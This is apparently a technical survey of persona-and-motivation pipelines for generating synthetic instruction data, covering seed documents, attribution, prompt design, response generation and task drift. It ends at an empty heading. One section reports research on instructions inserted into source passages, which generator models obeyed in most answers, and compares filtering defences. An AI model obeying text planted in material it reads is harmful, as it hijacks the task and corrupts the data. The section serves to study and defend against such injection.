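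The name RealQuestions is also slightly misleading. Zhu and colleagues describe all seven sources as human-labelled, but their table of dataset statistics lists UltraChat as synthetic. UltraChat has 208,000 conversations, roughly a tenth of the pool, and they don't report how many of its requests are among the 29,000. Anyone repeating the procedure should leave UltraChat out, because the demonstrations are meant to show the generator how people write.

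Instructions can be selected for rarity and difficulty instead of full marks from a judge, as in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025). A model tags each instruction by subject and skill, and the selection keeps every instruction with a tag that occurs fewer than 200 times. It also keeps the 50,000 instructions on which fine-tuning reduced a model's loss the least, on the theory that these are hard to follow. Some of them may not be, because the loss also falls very little when the model could already do the task or when the recorded answer is bad.

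Another option is to have people write the examples. For *SearchInstruct* (2025), a method for adapting models to specialist fields, experts wrote requests from a detailed list of subtopics. Their guidelines stressed questions that a model would struggle to derive from documents, such as ones that require abstract reasoning or subjective judgement. This is slow, but a few hundred such requests could fill gaps that more web text would not.

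RealQuestions works well as training data, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether it also gives the generator better demonstrations than a random sample of real requests would.

### Attribution: guessing who asked and why

A log records what somebody typed, but a demonstration for this design also needs a document, a user and a motivation. Zhu and colleagues fill these in by working backwards from the request, a step they call attribution. Llama 3 70B Instruct extracts the key concepts from the request, and a Google search for those concepts supplies the document, which is simply the top result. The same model then reads the request and the document and describes a scene in which someone with a certain identity and purpose would send that request. With $x$ again standing for the request, the last step is

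$$(u, m) \sim p(u, m \mid x, d)$$

During generation the order is reversed, and the request comes last.

The researchers wrote four examples by hand to show the model what a scene should look like. In one of them, the user asks the assistant to act as an online business expert. The user has a shop on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, and wants to use information about its best-selling products to make more money, perhaps by listing them on another website. The document is a beginner's guide to selling on Etsy. The scene begins "The user might be a vendor" and describes someone who wants to advertise his best sellers but doesn't know where or how. He wants concrete suggestions from an expert rather than general ones.

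Some of this follows from the request, since the sender evidently has a shop and wants more sales. The dislike of general advice is invented, though reasonable. There is also no sign that the sender had read the guide, which is for people who haven't opened a shop yet. The search found a page on the same subject, which isn't necessarily the page that prompted the question.

Another of the four involves more guesswork. The sender gives the assistant $100 and tells it to make as much money as possible, legally and without manual labour. According to the scene, the sender might be a high-school student who wants money for hobbies, but nothing in the request suggests either. The wording also closely matches a prompt that spread on social media in 2023 as HustleGPT, so the sender may only have wanted to see what would happen.

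The scenes are therefore guesses, some by the researchers and the rest by a model imitating them. The researchers hedged all four handwritten scenes with the words "might be". The finished records omit the hedge and describe the user simply as "A medical researcher" or "A family caregiver". The demonstrations can teach the generator what a plausible reason looks like, but they contain no evidence about people's actual reasons. If the model tends to write about students and small-business owners, the generator will learn to write about them too.

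A wrong guess does little direct harm, because the user and motivation never enter the training pair. Zhu and colleagues tested grounding only as a whole, so it isn't known whether more accurate guesses would produce better instructions. A simple improvement would be to prefer real requests in which the sender gives a reason, such as "my landlord wants an answer by Friday", so that the motivation comes from a person.

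The notes for the fourth handwritten example wrongly describe the error report a user pastes in as copied from the document. The report comes from a program for steering a robot, and the document is someone else's forum post about a similar error. The two reports have different file names and numbers, because the real user's details came from the user's own work. Labelling those details as copied trains the generator to take specifics from the document, although much of what makes a real request specific comes from outside it.

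### Text that acts as an instruction

Seed documents and example requests both contain text written by strangers, and a language model doesn't reliably separate text it should read from instructions it should follow. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, a study of data made by having a model ask and answer questions about documents. They sampled 512 passages each from one machine-learning paper, a set of clinical documents about ten patients, and a set of 16 other research papers. They then inserted a short instruction in the middle of each passage. A model wrote a request about the altered passage and answered it, seeing the passage both times.

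The researchers tried 17 kinds of inserted instruction on six models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Some instructions required a fixed phrase or a refusal, while others banned a particular task or imitated a policy notice. On average, another model judged that 87.7% of answers obeyed the inserted text instead of fulfilling the request.

Using a more capable model doesn't solve this. When the request was for a summary and the inserted text was an instruction not to summarise, the smallest Qwen3 model followed the inserted instruction 26% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter model 74%, and the 32-billion-parameter model 95%. The smallest model seems to have followed it less often mainly because it couldn't carry it out.

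Alimaskina and colleagues then tested three ways of cleaning the passages before any model read them.

| Defence | Answers that obeyed the inserted text | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | All |
| Delete segments that match suspicious keywords and patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Delete segments that a trained classifier flags | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Have a language model find and remove the insertions | 66.3% | 98.4% |

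The simplest method did best, probably in part because the insertions used familiar wording. It was weaker against instructions spread over several lines, such as a fake list of frequently asked questions, and an attacker who knew the patterns could word instructions to avoid them. The perfect score for keeping clean text was measured on research papers and medical documents. Ordinary web pages contain many harmless commands, in recipes, school rules and terms of service, so the filter might delete more clean text there. The study doesn't estimate how often real pages contain inserted instructions.

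These percentages describe answers, so the risk to a persona-and-motivation dataset depends on what the answering model is given. If it is given only the finished instruction, most hidden commands never reach it. Some still could, because Zhu and colleagues have the generator copy excerpts from the document into the request when the request needs them. Giving the answering model the whole page improved results in several other designs, but it also passes along any hidden commands, so developers who do this should clean the pages first.

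Leftover web code can distort the generated questions even when it contains no instructions. Alimaskina and colleagues scattered a block of meaningless markup through the same documents, like the code left behind when software strips a web page badly. Averaged over the six models, between 53% and 85% of the generated questions were about the markup, depending on the collection. Asking for four different questions at once reduced this to between 32% and 75%. Choosing a sentence in advance and requiring a question about it reduced the range to between 17% and 53%, although such questions can miss connections between distant parts of a document. A persona-and-motivation pipeline could similarly pick a passage from the body of the page and ask who would want help after reading it.

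## Writing the persona, the motivation and the instruction

Once a developer has documents and example requests, the generator can start writing. Zhu and colleagues divide the work into two steps. With $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the demonstrations, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ for two prompts, their formulas are

$$(u, m) = G(P_1, d, D)$$

$$x = G(P_2, d, u, m, D)$$

In the first step, the generator reads the document and some demonstrations, then writes a description of a user and their motivation. Each demonstration is a real request with the web page and scene that the researchers attached to it. In the second step, the generator reads the document and demonstrations again, along with the user and motivation, and plays the part of that user. It writes what the user would be most likely to say as the instruction.

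The equals signs are a simplification, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. The same document can therefore produce a nurse persona on one run and a hospital accountant on the next.

### Seven fields in one answer

The prompt that Zhu and colleagues print for this stage has the generator do everything at once. It returns a single block of JSON, a text format with labelled fields, in this order:

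| Field | What the generator writes |
|---|---|
| Thought | How it will design the scenario and the request to meet all the requirements |
| Scene | A paragraph leading from the document to somebody's request |
| Ability | The skills the task needs, such as planning or debugging |
| Knowledge | The subject matter |
| Extra information | Numbers, code or quotations that tie the request to the situation |
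| Output | The kind of answer the user expects |
| Query | The request itself |

The query has four components: ability, knowledge, output and extra information. In the handwritten example about the Etsy shop, the abilities are summarising, planning and guiding. The knowledge is business, online shops and advertising, and the output is a business plan or a list of concrete suggestions. The extra information is "Etsy store".

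A language model writes from left to right, so each field influences the ones after it. The components work as a brief for the query, and the extra information field is meant to carry details from the page into the request. The handwritten examples set a low standard for this field, with the entries "Etsy store", "$100", "None" and a pasted error report. Those examples guided the larger model that annotated the real requests, and its annotations became the generator's demonstrations, so the generator's entries may well be thin too.

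A developer could also use the components for checking, by counting the abilities to find gaps in the dataset or by searching for each piece of extra information in both the document and the query. Zhu and colleagues don't report doing either.

Models often do better when they reason before they answer, but putting the thought first makes the generator plan the query before it has invented anyone to ask it. The scene can then become a justification for a request the generator has already chosen. Putting the thought after the scene would let the person's situation lead to the request, as intended.

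### One call or two

The formulas describe two calls to the generator, but the printed prompt uses only one. It isn't clear which arrangement produced the million instructions. The published records have separate entries for user and motivation, as in the formulas, but don't include the four components.

The main advantage of separate calls is that a developer can reject a bad persona before generating an instruction from it. In the record based on the thank-you note, for example, the user is "A new employee in a creative agency" who wants to know how to keep up a collaborative atmosphere in "their own team". New employees don't usually run a team, so a judge could reject the persona and motivation at that point. The fault is harder to see once the instruction exists, because a question about team culture looks reasonable by itself.

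With two calls, a developer can also generate several personas and keep the best, use a stronger model for one of the steps, or hold the persona fixed while trying different instruction prompts. However, the generator has to process the document and demonstrations twice, although storing the processed text can avoid some of this. A single call is simpler and uses less compute, and it makes sense if nearly all the personas are usable.

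*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) generates training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. A model first writes a task template that includes the user's reason and has placeholders for names and numbers. A separate judge then scores the template out of five for clarity, coherence, completeness, naturalness and specificity. Only templates that score above a threshold go further, and the model writes the user's message several steps later.

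### What the rules are for

Zhu and colleagues attach a long list of rules to the query. Most of them address a real problem, and most have a cost.

The trained model will see only the instruction, so the instruction has to be answerable without the document. If it depends on something in the document, the generator must copy that in. Omissions are hard for the generator to notice because it has the document in its context. None of the five instructions that Zhu and colleagues print contains more than a phrase from its page, and the home-care request refers to a cleaning package without listing what the package includes.

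Zhu and colleagues' rule leaves the generator to decide which parts of the passage matter. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this judgement by making each instruction either "contextual", with the whole passage inside the request, or "standalone", with the passage serving only as inspiration. Both are easy to check. When a request needs an excerpt, Patel and colleagues' model writes only the opening and closing words of the passage inside special tags, and a program copies the rest from the document. This saves computation and prevents the model from changing a number halfway through a quotation.

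The generator must avoid queries that would require a web search. This rule makes sense if the answering model can't search, since it would otherwise have to invent the facts. But it also excludes questions about news, prices and local services, which people often ask. Many assistants can now search the web, and a dataset made under this rule doesn't train them to decide when to search.

The rule against simple copying or extracting is meant to prevent comprehension questions, but it also discourages ordinary requests such as finding the notice period in a contract. Developers who want those requests can add data from a design like Web Reconstruction.

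Zhu and colleagues ask for tasks that are "challenging for the most capable AI". They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learners develop most on tasks just beyond their present ability, but their rule goes much further. The main model they train has 8 billion parameters, and a task just beyond its ability would be easy for the most capable AI. The generator is just as small, so it's in a poor position to judge what a much stronger model would find hard. It can add conditions, and the instructions printed in the paper have plenty, including a cost-benefit analysis and several step-by-step guides. The added conditions often make the instructions less like what people send. A harder request also makes it more likely that the answer in the training pair is wrong.

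The prompt ends with seven further requirements, which are the same criteria the judge uses to score instructions, so the generator is told in advance how its output will be scored. About 45% of its unfiltered instructions received full marks, compared with 4% of the real requests. One criterion is creativity, which may be why four of the five printed instructions ask how to design or create something. Some requests, such as asking why a boiler has started to bang, involve very little creativity.

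### A parent, a child and a page about health

One of the printed records begins with a short article about children's health. It says more and more children are overweight, healthy living comes down to good choices and habits, and children need to leave their video games and televisions and get moving. The user is "A health-conscious parent". In the motivation, this parent was looking online for ways to encourage their child, found the article, and wants a personalised plan.

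The instruction asks for such a plan for a 10-year-old. The table traces its details.

| Detail in the instruction | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A personalised health plan | The motivation |
| Healthy habits | The page and the motivation |
| Reducing the risk of obesity | The page |
| Fun physical activities | Loosely from the page, which recommends moving about and calls healthy living enjoyable |
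| The child mostly plays video games | The page's remark about children in general, turned into a fact about this child |
| The child is sedentary | Inferred from the page's advice |
| The child is 10 | Invented |
| Dietary recommendations | Mostly invented, since the page barely mentions food |
| A daily routine, a step-by-step guide and later adjustments | Invented |
| The child's interests | Nowhere, apart from video games |

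The instruction doesn't reflect the persona. It refers to "a 10-year-old child" rather than "my child", so a teacher or a nurse could equally have sent it. The plan came from the motivation, but most of the motivation describes how the parent came across the article, and none of it indicates why they need help today.

Here is an invented alternative from the same page. The user is a father who gets home at half past six. His son gave up football in the autumn, the school nurse has mentioned the boy's weight, and taking away the games console led to a row. He might write:

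> My son's 10 and he packed in football in the autumn. Now he's on the Xbox from when he gets in until I'm back at half six. Banning it just starts a row. What could he do indoors on his own that he won't hate?

These details are invented too, but they narrow the answer more. They rule out an after-school club, a family bike ride on a Tuesday and a ban on the console. In the published instruction, the routine, the diet, the guide and the adjustments make the answer longer without narrowing it much. An invented detail is useful if removing it would change a good answer.

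### How much persona to write

Zhu and colleagues describe each user with a label of a few words. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a study of personas for testing customer-service agents, includes far more detailed personas. In one retail task, the original instructions describe a customer called Yusuf Hernandez as "shy, rigid". The expanded persona puts him on a crowded, screeching subway train with a heavy shopping bag, typing with one hand on a cracked screen and terrified of getting his exchange wrong. It also gives him several habits, such as writing in bursts and holding back information. If the agent asks him to identify himself, he gives only his name and waits.

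That level of detail suits a long conversation, where reticence and impatience have time to show, but most of it would be wasted in a single request. The generator may also mention the cracked screen simply because it is in the persona.

A set of short fields is a reasonable compromise. *Close the Loop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes InfTool, a system that also makes data for agents. Each of its user profiles has an identity, a scenario, a technical level, a communication style, an urgency and some preferences. Three of these have fixed options, such as beginner, intermediate or advanced for technical level. InfTool's generator chooses the values, so it may keep producing the same few combinations. A developer could instead set the values in advance, for example by making half the users beginners.

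A persona can also show in the wording alone. One request in Teknium and colleagues' data begins "need u to fix our disease tracking dashboard" and complains that the existing code is garbage and slows down with more than a hundred farms loaded. The sender's trade, problem and mood are clear without any self-description.

### Showing or hiding the motivation

Zhu and colleagues have no rule about whether the instruction should reveal the motivation, so it depends on what the generator writes. In the record about fading between two images, the motivation describes a developer who has experience with storyboard animations and needs help with one effect. The instruction leaves out that experience, so a good answer to it might start with basics the developer doesn't need.

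Sun and colleagues hide the motivation on purpose. For each task their model writes three texts:

- **A grounded instruction** with every detail filled in, such as a request to grant a named visitor access to a building. This is for reference, and the agent never sees it.
- **A motivation context**, such as a client meeting in an hour.
- **A startup query**, which is the user's first message. It mentions only one immediate problem, such as trouble with building access.

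The agent has to ask which door and which visitor. A simulated user can answer because a hidden prompt contains the missing facts. Sun and colleagues call this withholding of facts the "Information Hiding Principle". It is realistic because people seldom give every detail at the start.

It works because the conversation continues. In a dataset of single requests, nobody can reply, so anything the instruction leaves out is lost. The simplest policy is to include whatever would change a good answer and leave out the rest. The father in the invented example can omit the nurse's remark, but he has to mention that his son is alone until half past six. If a developer wants requests with important facts missing, the training response should ask for those facts instead of guessing.

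### What the user knows and doesn't know

Agent pipelines need more careful records of the user than SynthQuestions does, because a simulated user has to stay consistent over several turns and the developer has to know whether the agent succeeded.

| Part of the record | SynthQuestions | AgentSkiller | InfTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A short label | A persona with a specific problem | A profile with several fields |
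| Why | Motivation | Motivation context | The information the user lacks |
| What the user knows | No field in the published records | A hidden prompt for the simulated user | A list of known facts |
| First message | The complete instruction | One immediate problem | A clear request containing the known facts |
| Test of success | None | The correct actions in the software | A goal, the expected tools and criteria for success |

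InfTool's distinction between known and unknown information is the most useful idea here for people working from web pages. In the published example, a logistics coordinator has frozen goods to ship and knows the weight and starting point but not the cost, so they ask for a quote. Li and colleagues treat this gap in knowledge as the motivation. It is better than "has read an article and wants to learn more" because it leads directly to a question.

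Their prompt also requires each known fact to be an actual value, such as a specific account number, not just a statement that the user has an account. Each fact comes with a note of how the user knows it and whether it is definite or approximate. If Zhu and colleagues' generator had filled in such a list for the health-conscious parent, it would have had to specify what the child likes doing before asking the assistant to take that into account.

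*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes a task with a third kind of information, which the user knows but won't disclose. The user, Yusuf Hernandez, wants his default address changed to one in Washington, DC. He doesn't want to reveal the address, but it appears in one of his orders. People also withhold things from assistants out of embarrassment or caution, and a generator is unlikely to reproduce this unless the record has a field for withheld information.

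These lists assume that users think in an orderly way, and Li and colleagues concede that their simulated users are more rational than real people. Someone with a strange rash or a confusing tax letter may not be able to say what they don't know, and that may be why they are asking.

### Choosing the generator

Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B Instruct to write the scenes for the 29,000 real requests, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has about a ninth of the parameters, to generate the new users, motivations and instructions. This is a sensible way to save money, because the larger model works on a small set and the smaller one imitates the results a million times.

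One of their experiments suggests that the document matters more than the size of the generator. They had the 70B model write new instructions from real examples alone, with no document, user or motivation. Llama 3 8B scored 10.64 or 10.85 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 100,000 of these, depending on how they picked the examples. It scored 15.63 after training on 100,000 instructions from SynthQuestions. Filtering may explain some of the difference, since they filtered SynthQuestions and don't say whether they filtered the other sets.

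Even smaller models can do some of this work. Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models rewrite web pages as maths problems for pre-training, and data from the 1-billion-parameter model led to a higher average benchmark score than data from the 27-billion one (15.31 versus 14.76). With a more complicated prompt that required planning before rewriting, the 4-billion model did better than the 1-billion one (14.58 versus 13.72). Zhu and colleagues' prompt is much closer to the complicated one, because it has seven fields and a long list of rules, so a 1-billion-parameter model would probably struggle with it.

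However, a generator that follows the prompt more reliably doesn't always produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues compared two generators of the same size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, on the maths prompt. In samples of 1,000 outputs each, Qwen3 always produced a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's data was better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to what they call template collapse, in which a very consistent generator keeps writing the same thing. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen3's 10,000 outputs started with "Problem:". A developer choosing a generator should therefore read a few hundred outputs in a row, since each one may look fine by itself.

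A small model can also learn the task from a large one. Patel and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model fill in templates for about 100,000 documents and trained their 3-billion-parameter model on the results. They used the small model to generate many more examples, had the large model pick out the good ones, and trained again. This takes more effort than writing a prompt, but it is worthwhile when generating a billion instructions.

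### Several requests from one page

Zhu and colleagues' prompt produces one query per document. This is a natural choice when web pages are nearly unlimited, because a query about a new page adds more novelty than a second query about an old one. Several queries per document make more sense in a specialist field with few documents.

Patel and colleagues generate six instruction-answer pairs for each page. They keep a random selection whose total length doesn't exceed that of the page, which leaves about three pairs on average. They set this limit to make their pre-training comparison fair, but it also stops a short page from dominating the data.

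Personas are an easy way to make such requests differ. Before writing any instructions, the generator can list four people who might read the page, each with a different problem. Listing them in one call is important because four independent calls may well produce the same health-conscious parent four times. Teknium and colleagues change the passage instead. They might turn an encyclopedia article into a rap song, then ask for a rhetorical analysis of the song or a programming problem inspired by it. This produces varied instructions, but not many users would make requests like these.

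### Writing the responses

A developer also has to decide whether the model that writes the response should see the document. The two options are

$$y \sim p(y \mid x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, d)$$

Zhu and colleagues don't state which they used, or which model wrote the responses for fine-tuning, and neither does the trained model's Hugging Face page. They describe only the preference stage, in which Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote five responses to each instruction. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The average turn in SynthQuestions is 802 tokens, compared with 346 in OpenHermes, another synthetic dataset of a million instructions. All five printed instructions are under 80 words, so most of that length probably comes from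 the responses.

Not giving the responder the document matches how people will use the assistant, but it means the facts come from the responder's memory, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the dataset for false content. Giving the responder the document improved results in several of the designs described earlier, but it is risky when the trained model won't see the page. Suppose the full home-care advertisement had listed the contents of the basic package. A responder with the advertisement could describe them correctly, and the training pair would then contain a confident answer with details that aren't in the request. A model trained on many such pairs is trained to state details it can't know.

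The effect of giving the responder the page depends on the request. The page adds almost nothing to the child-health plan, but it adds to the thyroid answer the two tests that the researchers had already developed, which the imagined user needs to hear about. A reasonable rule is to give the responder the document when it contains public knowledge that a good assistant might have learned, and to withhold it when it contains the private details of one business or person. If the user would have the page in front of them, it is best to paste it into the instruction.

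*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a pipeline that always keeps the document with the question. It rewrites public documents so thoroughly that a model can't answer from memory, and a teacher model then writes the answer. Training on this data raised a long-document score from 62.6 to 69.8 and an instruction-following score from 57.7 to 71.7, but lowered the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 20.9 to 18.7. Such data trains a model to use the material it is given, whereas persona-and-motivation data mostly trains it to answer from what it knows.

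The best responder depends on the difficulty of the task. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) concerns computer-checked proofs that software behaves correctly. A model trained on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of a set of proof tasks with 100 attempts at each, and one trained on examples from the lighter o4-mini solved 15%. For everyday instructions, a smaller teacher model can work better. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) describes a system that assigns each prompt to the teacher most likely to help a given student model. Small students often learned more from small teachers, and teachers that write long chains of reasoning were worth using only for certain complex prompts. Since Zhu and colleagues ask for requests that would challenge the most capable AI, they need a strong responder for at least the hardest ones.

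Teknium and colleagues use a separate answer generator for each type of instruction, with its own guidance. A judge then grades each instruction and its answer on criteria such as relevance, style and tone. The judge is always a different model from the one that answered, to guard against self-preference. If an answer fails, the answering model tries again until it passes or reaches a limit, and pairs that never pass are dropped. Retrying improves answers but can't fix a flawed instruction. If the instruction lacks a fact that the answer depends on, repeated attempts may select the answer in which the gap is hardest to notice.

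## Task drift: finding it and filtering it out

At each step between the document and the finished training pair, a model can change the task. The persona may have little to do with the page, or the motivation may not fit the persona. The instruction may leave out something the motivation requires, and the response may answer a different question from the one in the instruction. Some of these changes are harmless, so before filtering, a developer has to decide which parts of the task should stay the same.

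### Where drift enters

Suppose the seed document is a page about repotting lemon trees. These invented examples show what can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Example of drift |
|---|---|
| Document to persona | The user is a restaurant owner with no plants |
| Persona to motivation | A first-time gardener wants to plan a commercial orchard |
| Motivation to instruction | The gardener has only a shady balcony, but the request doesn't mention it |
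| Instruction to response | The gardener asks whether to repot in winter, and the answer explains how to repot |

Small error rates add up over a chain like this. If each step preserved the task 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 19% of the records would contain at least one change to the task.

In the SynthQuestions record based on a thank-you note, the drift begins between the persona and the motivation. A new employee is a fair persona for the note's writer, but the motivation refers to "their own team", which could mean a team they manage or just the one they have joined. The instruction then asks for "actionable steps" to build a collaborative culture and maintain it over time, as a manager would. A newcomer would be more likely to ask how to get to know people. The instruction also repeats the note's phrase "one big family", so it would pass a check for words from the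 page.

In the record about fading between two images, the instruction drops the platform implied by the source page. The page mentions the command `storyboard.begin()` and a "tapped" event, which suggest one of Microsoft's Windows frameworks. It also says to make the animation "with blend", which probably refers to Blend, Microsoft's design tool for this kind of work. The generator changed this to a "blend effect" and left the other clues out of both the motivation and the instruction. The instruction asks only for a storyboard animation in "a mobile app". On Apple's phones a storyboard is a file that lays out an app's screens, so the answering model could easily write code for the wrong system.

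Zhu and colleagues couldn't have caught either change with their quality judge, which reads only the finished instruction.

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of drift in the response. The researchers had a model merge weak training examples into new ones. A simple version of the method produced an instruction to list leading semiconductor companies and to say whether a black mamba or a black sea bass is a fish, but the response answered only the question about the fish.

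### When leaving the page matters

In a persona-and-motivation dataset, the page often serves only to prompt a request. The church member who asked about heat pumps used only one fact from the village hall's notice, and the request was better for it. Requests also move away from their starting point in some other designs. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes office tasks from real documents, and its final instructions have an average embedding similarity of only 0.33 to the tasks they started from. The pipeline's filters check for faults other than drift, such as attached files that don't suit the task, and reduce 10,000 seed documents to about 4,000 tasks.

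Overall similarity is a poor test for drift because it can miss serious changes. For example, "over £500" and "under £500" differ by one word.

Departure from the source task becomes a fault when the developer needed the instruction to practise that task, or when the training pair includes a label or limit that the instruction has to match. Yang and colleagues give a clear example of the first case. In their source examples, the task is to write a short review of an app, given its package name and a star rating. One answer is just "faster". The merged example keeps a package name and the phrase "5-star review", but the review task is replaced by a comparison of user feedback to a compass and a question about how to "further explore the metaphor of apps as companions". A check for key terms could still pass this example because the terms are still there.

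Yang and colleagues had earlier shown this output as an example of their method, but reclassified it as a failure after checking it against the sources. They also had several people check 30 random outputs. Of these, 28 asked a clear question and 28 gave enough context, but only 20 used their sources properly, 18 had a faithful answer and 14 passed every check. Reading only the questions would have missed most of the failures.

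Yet training on these flawed examples helped. Mistral 7B averaged 52.2 over five benchmarks after training on the 54,888 merged examples, compared with 45.7 after training on the 123,786 weak originals. A pair that drifts from its source can still be useful, because the new question and answer may still fit each other.

Where specific requirements have to survive, it is possible to define drift more exactly. Let $C$ be the set of intended requirements and $C'$ the set that a careful reader would find in the instruction. Then

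$$\text{dropped} = C \setminus C', \qquad \text{added} = C' \setminus C$$

where $C \setminus C'$ means everything in $C$ that is not in $C'$. A reversed requirement appears in both sets, because the original has gone and its opposite has taken its place.

### A test on car searches

Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, studied drift in queries whose intended requirements were known exactly. Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace, supplied structured searches, each with values for some of 47 possible fields, such as make, maximum price and search radius. Six language models turned these searches into sentences that a shopper might type, producing 118,098 queries, each paired with its original fields.

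The researchers wanted to use the pairs to train a parser, a small model that turns a typed query back into fields. Drift matters a great deal here because if a query leaves out the maximum price but its label still includes one, the parser is trained to make up a price.

They used nine types of prompt. The plain one gave the model only the search and asked for a faithful query. Others added one or more of these:

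- **Personality.** Each of five traits, such as extraversion, was high, low or neutral, with matching hints about wording.
- **Adjectives.** The prompt suggested words such as "sleek" or "affordable" where they suited the car.
- **Syntax.** The prompt asked for a particular form, such as a question or a bare noun phrase.

These three can be combined in seven ways. The ninth prompt described a person from a particular part of the UK and included 3 to 15 facts about the area's residents. Each model wrote queries for the same searches under all nine prompts, so the prompts can be compared fairly.

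Ventirozos and colleagues trained one parser per prompt type, each on about 11,000 queries, and another on a mixture. They tested the parsers on 1,214 human-written queries. They scored each parser by F1, which combines the share of its field-value pairs that were correct with the share of all correct pairs that it found.

They also looked for drift in 9,000 synthetic test queries, spread evenly over the prompts. They had trained each of the ten parsers three times, which gave 30 attempts at every query. For 927 queries, none of the attempts was completely right. Such a query might be a fair but unusual wording, or it might have drifted. A committee of three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each of the 927 with its original fields and voted on whether it was faithful. The three models weren't told which model or prompt had produced the query. The committee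 judged 345 of the queries (37.2%) unfaithful.

| Prompt | Parser F1 | Queries that every parser missed | Share of these that judges found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.98 | 73 | 31.5% |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 127 | 37.8% |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 72 | 33.3% |
| Personality | 77.99 | 85 | 28.2% |
| Adjectives, syntax | 78.55 | 116 | 39.7% |
| Personality, syntax | 79.05 | 120 | 41.7% |
| Demographics | 79.19 | 129 | 37.2% |
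| Personality, adjectives | 79.40 | 82 | 36.6% |
| Personality, adjectives, syntax | 79.62 | 123 | 42.3% |

The 37.2% figure covers only the hard cases, the queries on which every parser failed. Drift is one cause of such failures, so this share can't be applied to the whole dataset. The 345 drifted queries are 3.8% of the 9,000, but the overall rate could be higher because the judges never saw the other 8,073. Some of those may have drifted in ways the parsers had learned to correct for. For instance, if the generators usually left out the sort order, a parser could learn to fill in the most common one and get the right answer from a faulty query.

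Estimating the overall rate of drift requires a random sample. *SPFT-SQL* (2025) had a model write questions from database queries, and human checkers found 56.5% of 200 questions faithful at first and 93.5% after the developers had improved the model. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a study of simulated users who revise their requests, 96% of a sample of 100 messages were faithful to the planned change. These tasks differ from car searches, so neither figure gives the rate there, but drift can evidently be common or rare depending on the generator and its instructions.

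The prompt with the highest share of unfaithful hard cases also produced the best parser, though its lead over the personality-and-adjectives prompt and over the mixture (79.36) is within the margin of error. Varied wording apparently helped the parser more than drift hurt it. Ventirozos and colleagues didn't retrain a parser without the unfaithful queries, so the size of that harm is unknown.

### What the models dropped, added and reversed

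Each judge gave a short reason for its verdict, and the researchers categorized the reasons by searching them for keywords. Of 948 reasons for an unfaithful verdict, 57.3% were about something missing, 15.7% about something added and 6.8% about a reversal. These shares are rough, because a reason can fit several categories or none.

The most common kind of addition widened a choice, for example by turning a search for five doors into "3 or 5 doors". Reversals affected ordered values, such as a minimum price of £500 that became "under £500" and a sort from the highest price down that became "lowest to highest". Nearly all of the reversals came from two of the open-weight models, Hunyuan-A13B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

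The demographic prompt caused its own error, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes put the persona's town and attitude to money into the query. A search with no location or price became "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster". This is a fault here because the label was fixed before the persona existed, but the developer of a dataset like SynthQuestions would want the persona to shape the request. A developer who wants this effect should write the label after the query, or put the persona's preferences into both.

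Drift varied widely between models. The judges faulted more than half of the hard cases from Hunyuan-A13B, more than half from the DeepSeek model, and none of the 78 from Qwen3. These figures aren't a fair ranking because each model worked from a different set of searches. Still, a prompt that avoids drift with one model may not avoid it with another, so it is worth checking a sample again after changing models.

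### Why short queries lost their limits

The four prompt types with a syntax instruction, which copied the grammar of real web searches, produced more lifelike queries. The embeddings of these queries were the closest to those of a month of real queries from Autotrader's site. Three of the four prompt types also had the highest shares of unfaithful hard cases, and the fourth was close behind.

This is probably because short searches leave out small words. A price needs a word such as "under" or "from" to show whether it is a maximum or a minimum, and a distance needs "within". In an invented example, a search for a Ford Fiesta under £5,000, within 30 miles, cheapest first, might be reduced to the keywords "Ford Fiesta £5,000 30 miles". The price could then be a target or a minimum, 30 miles could be the mileage, and the sort order is lost.

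The results for different forms fit this explanation. Among the hard cases, the judges found 43.4% of bare noun phrases and 41.8% of keyword queries unfaithful, compared with 25.7% of noun phrases followed by a preposition, as in "a Fiesta under £5,000". But that last group had only 35 queries, and the researchers didn't run an experiment that restored the missing words and changed nothing else.

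Real shoppers have this problem less because they specify less in their searches. The 15,304 real queries averaged 4.8 words, with a median of three, and 83% had no word such as "under" or "within". Typical examples are "BMW 330i" and "electric corsa". The synthetic queries averaged 17.6 words, and those that people wrote for the study averaged 14.3. Of the 23 fields that the live site supports, a synthetic query had to express 5.1 on average and a real one 2.4.

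The syntax prompts therefore required the style of a short search with the contents of a long one, and the resulting queries often left out a limit. A sensible fix is to match the style to the number of requirements, using keywords for one or two and a full sentence for six. Ventirozos and colleagues recommend checking that the words expressing limits are still present, which is easy to automate. The same conflict could arise in SynthQuestions if a developer asked for terse messages but kept the rule that every request should be complex.

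### Checking the judges by hand

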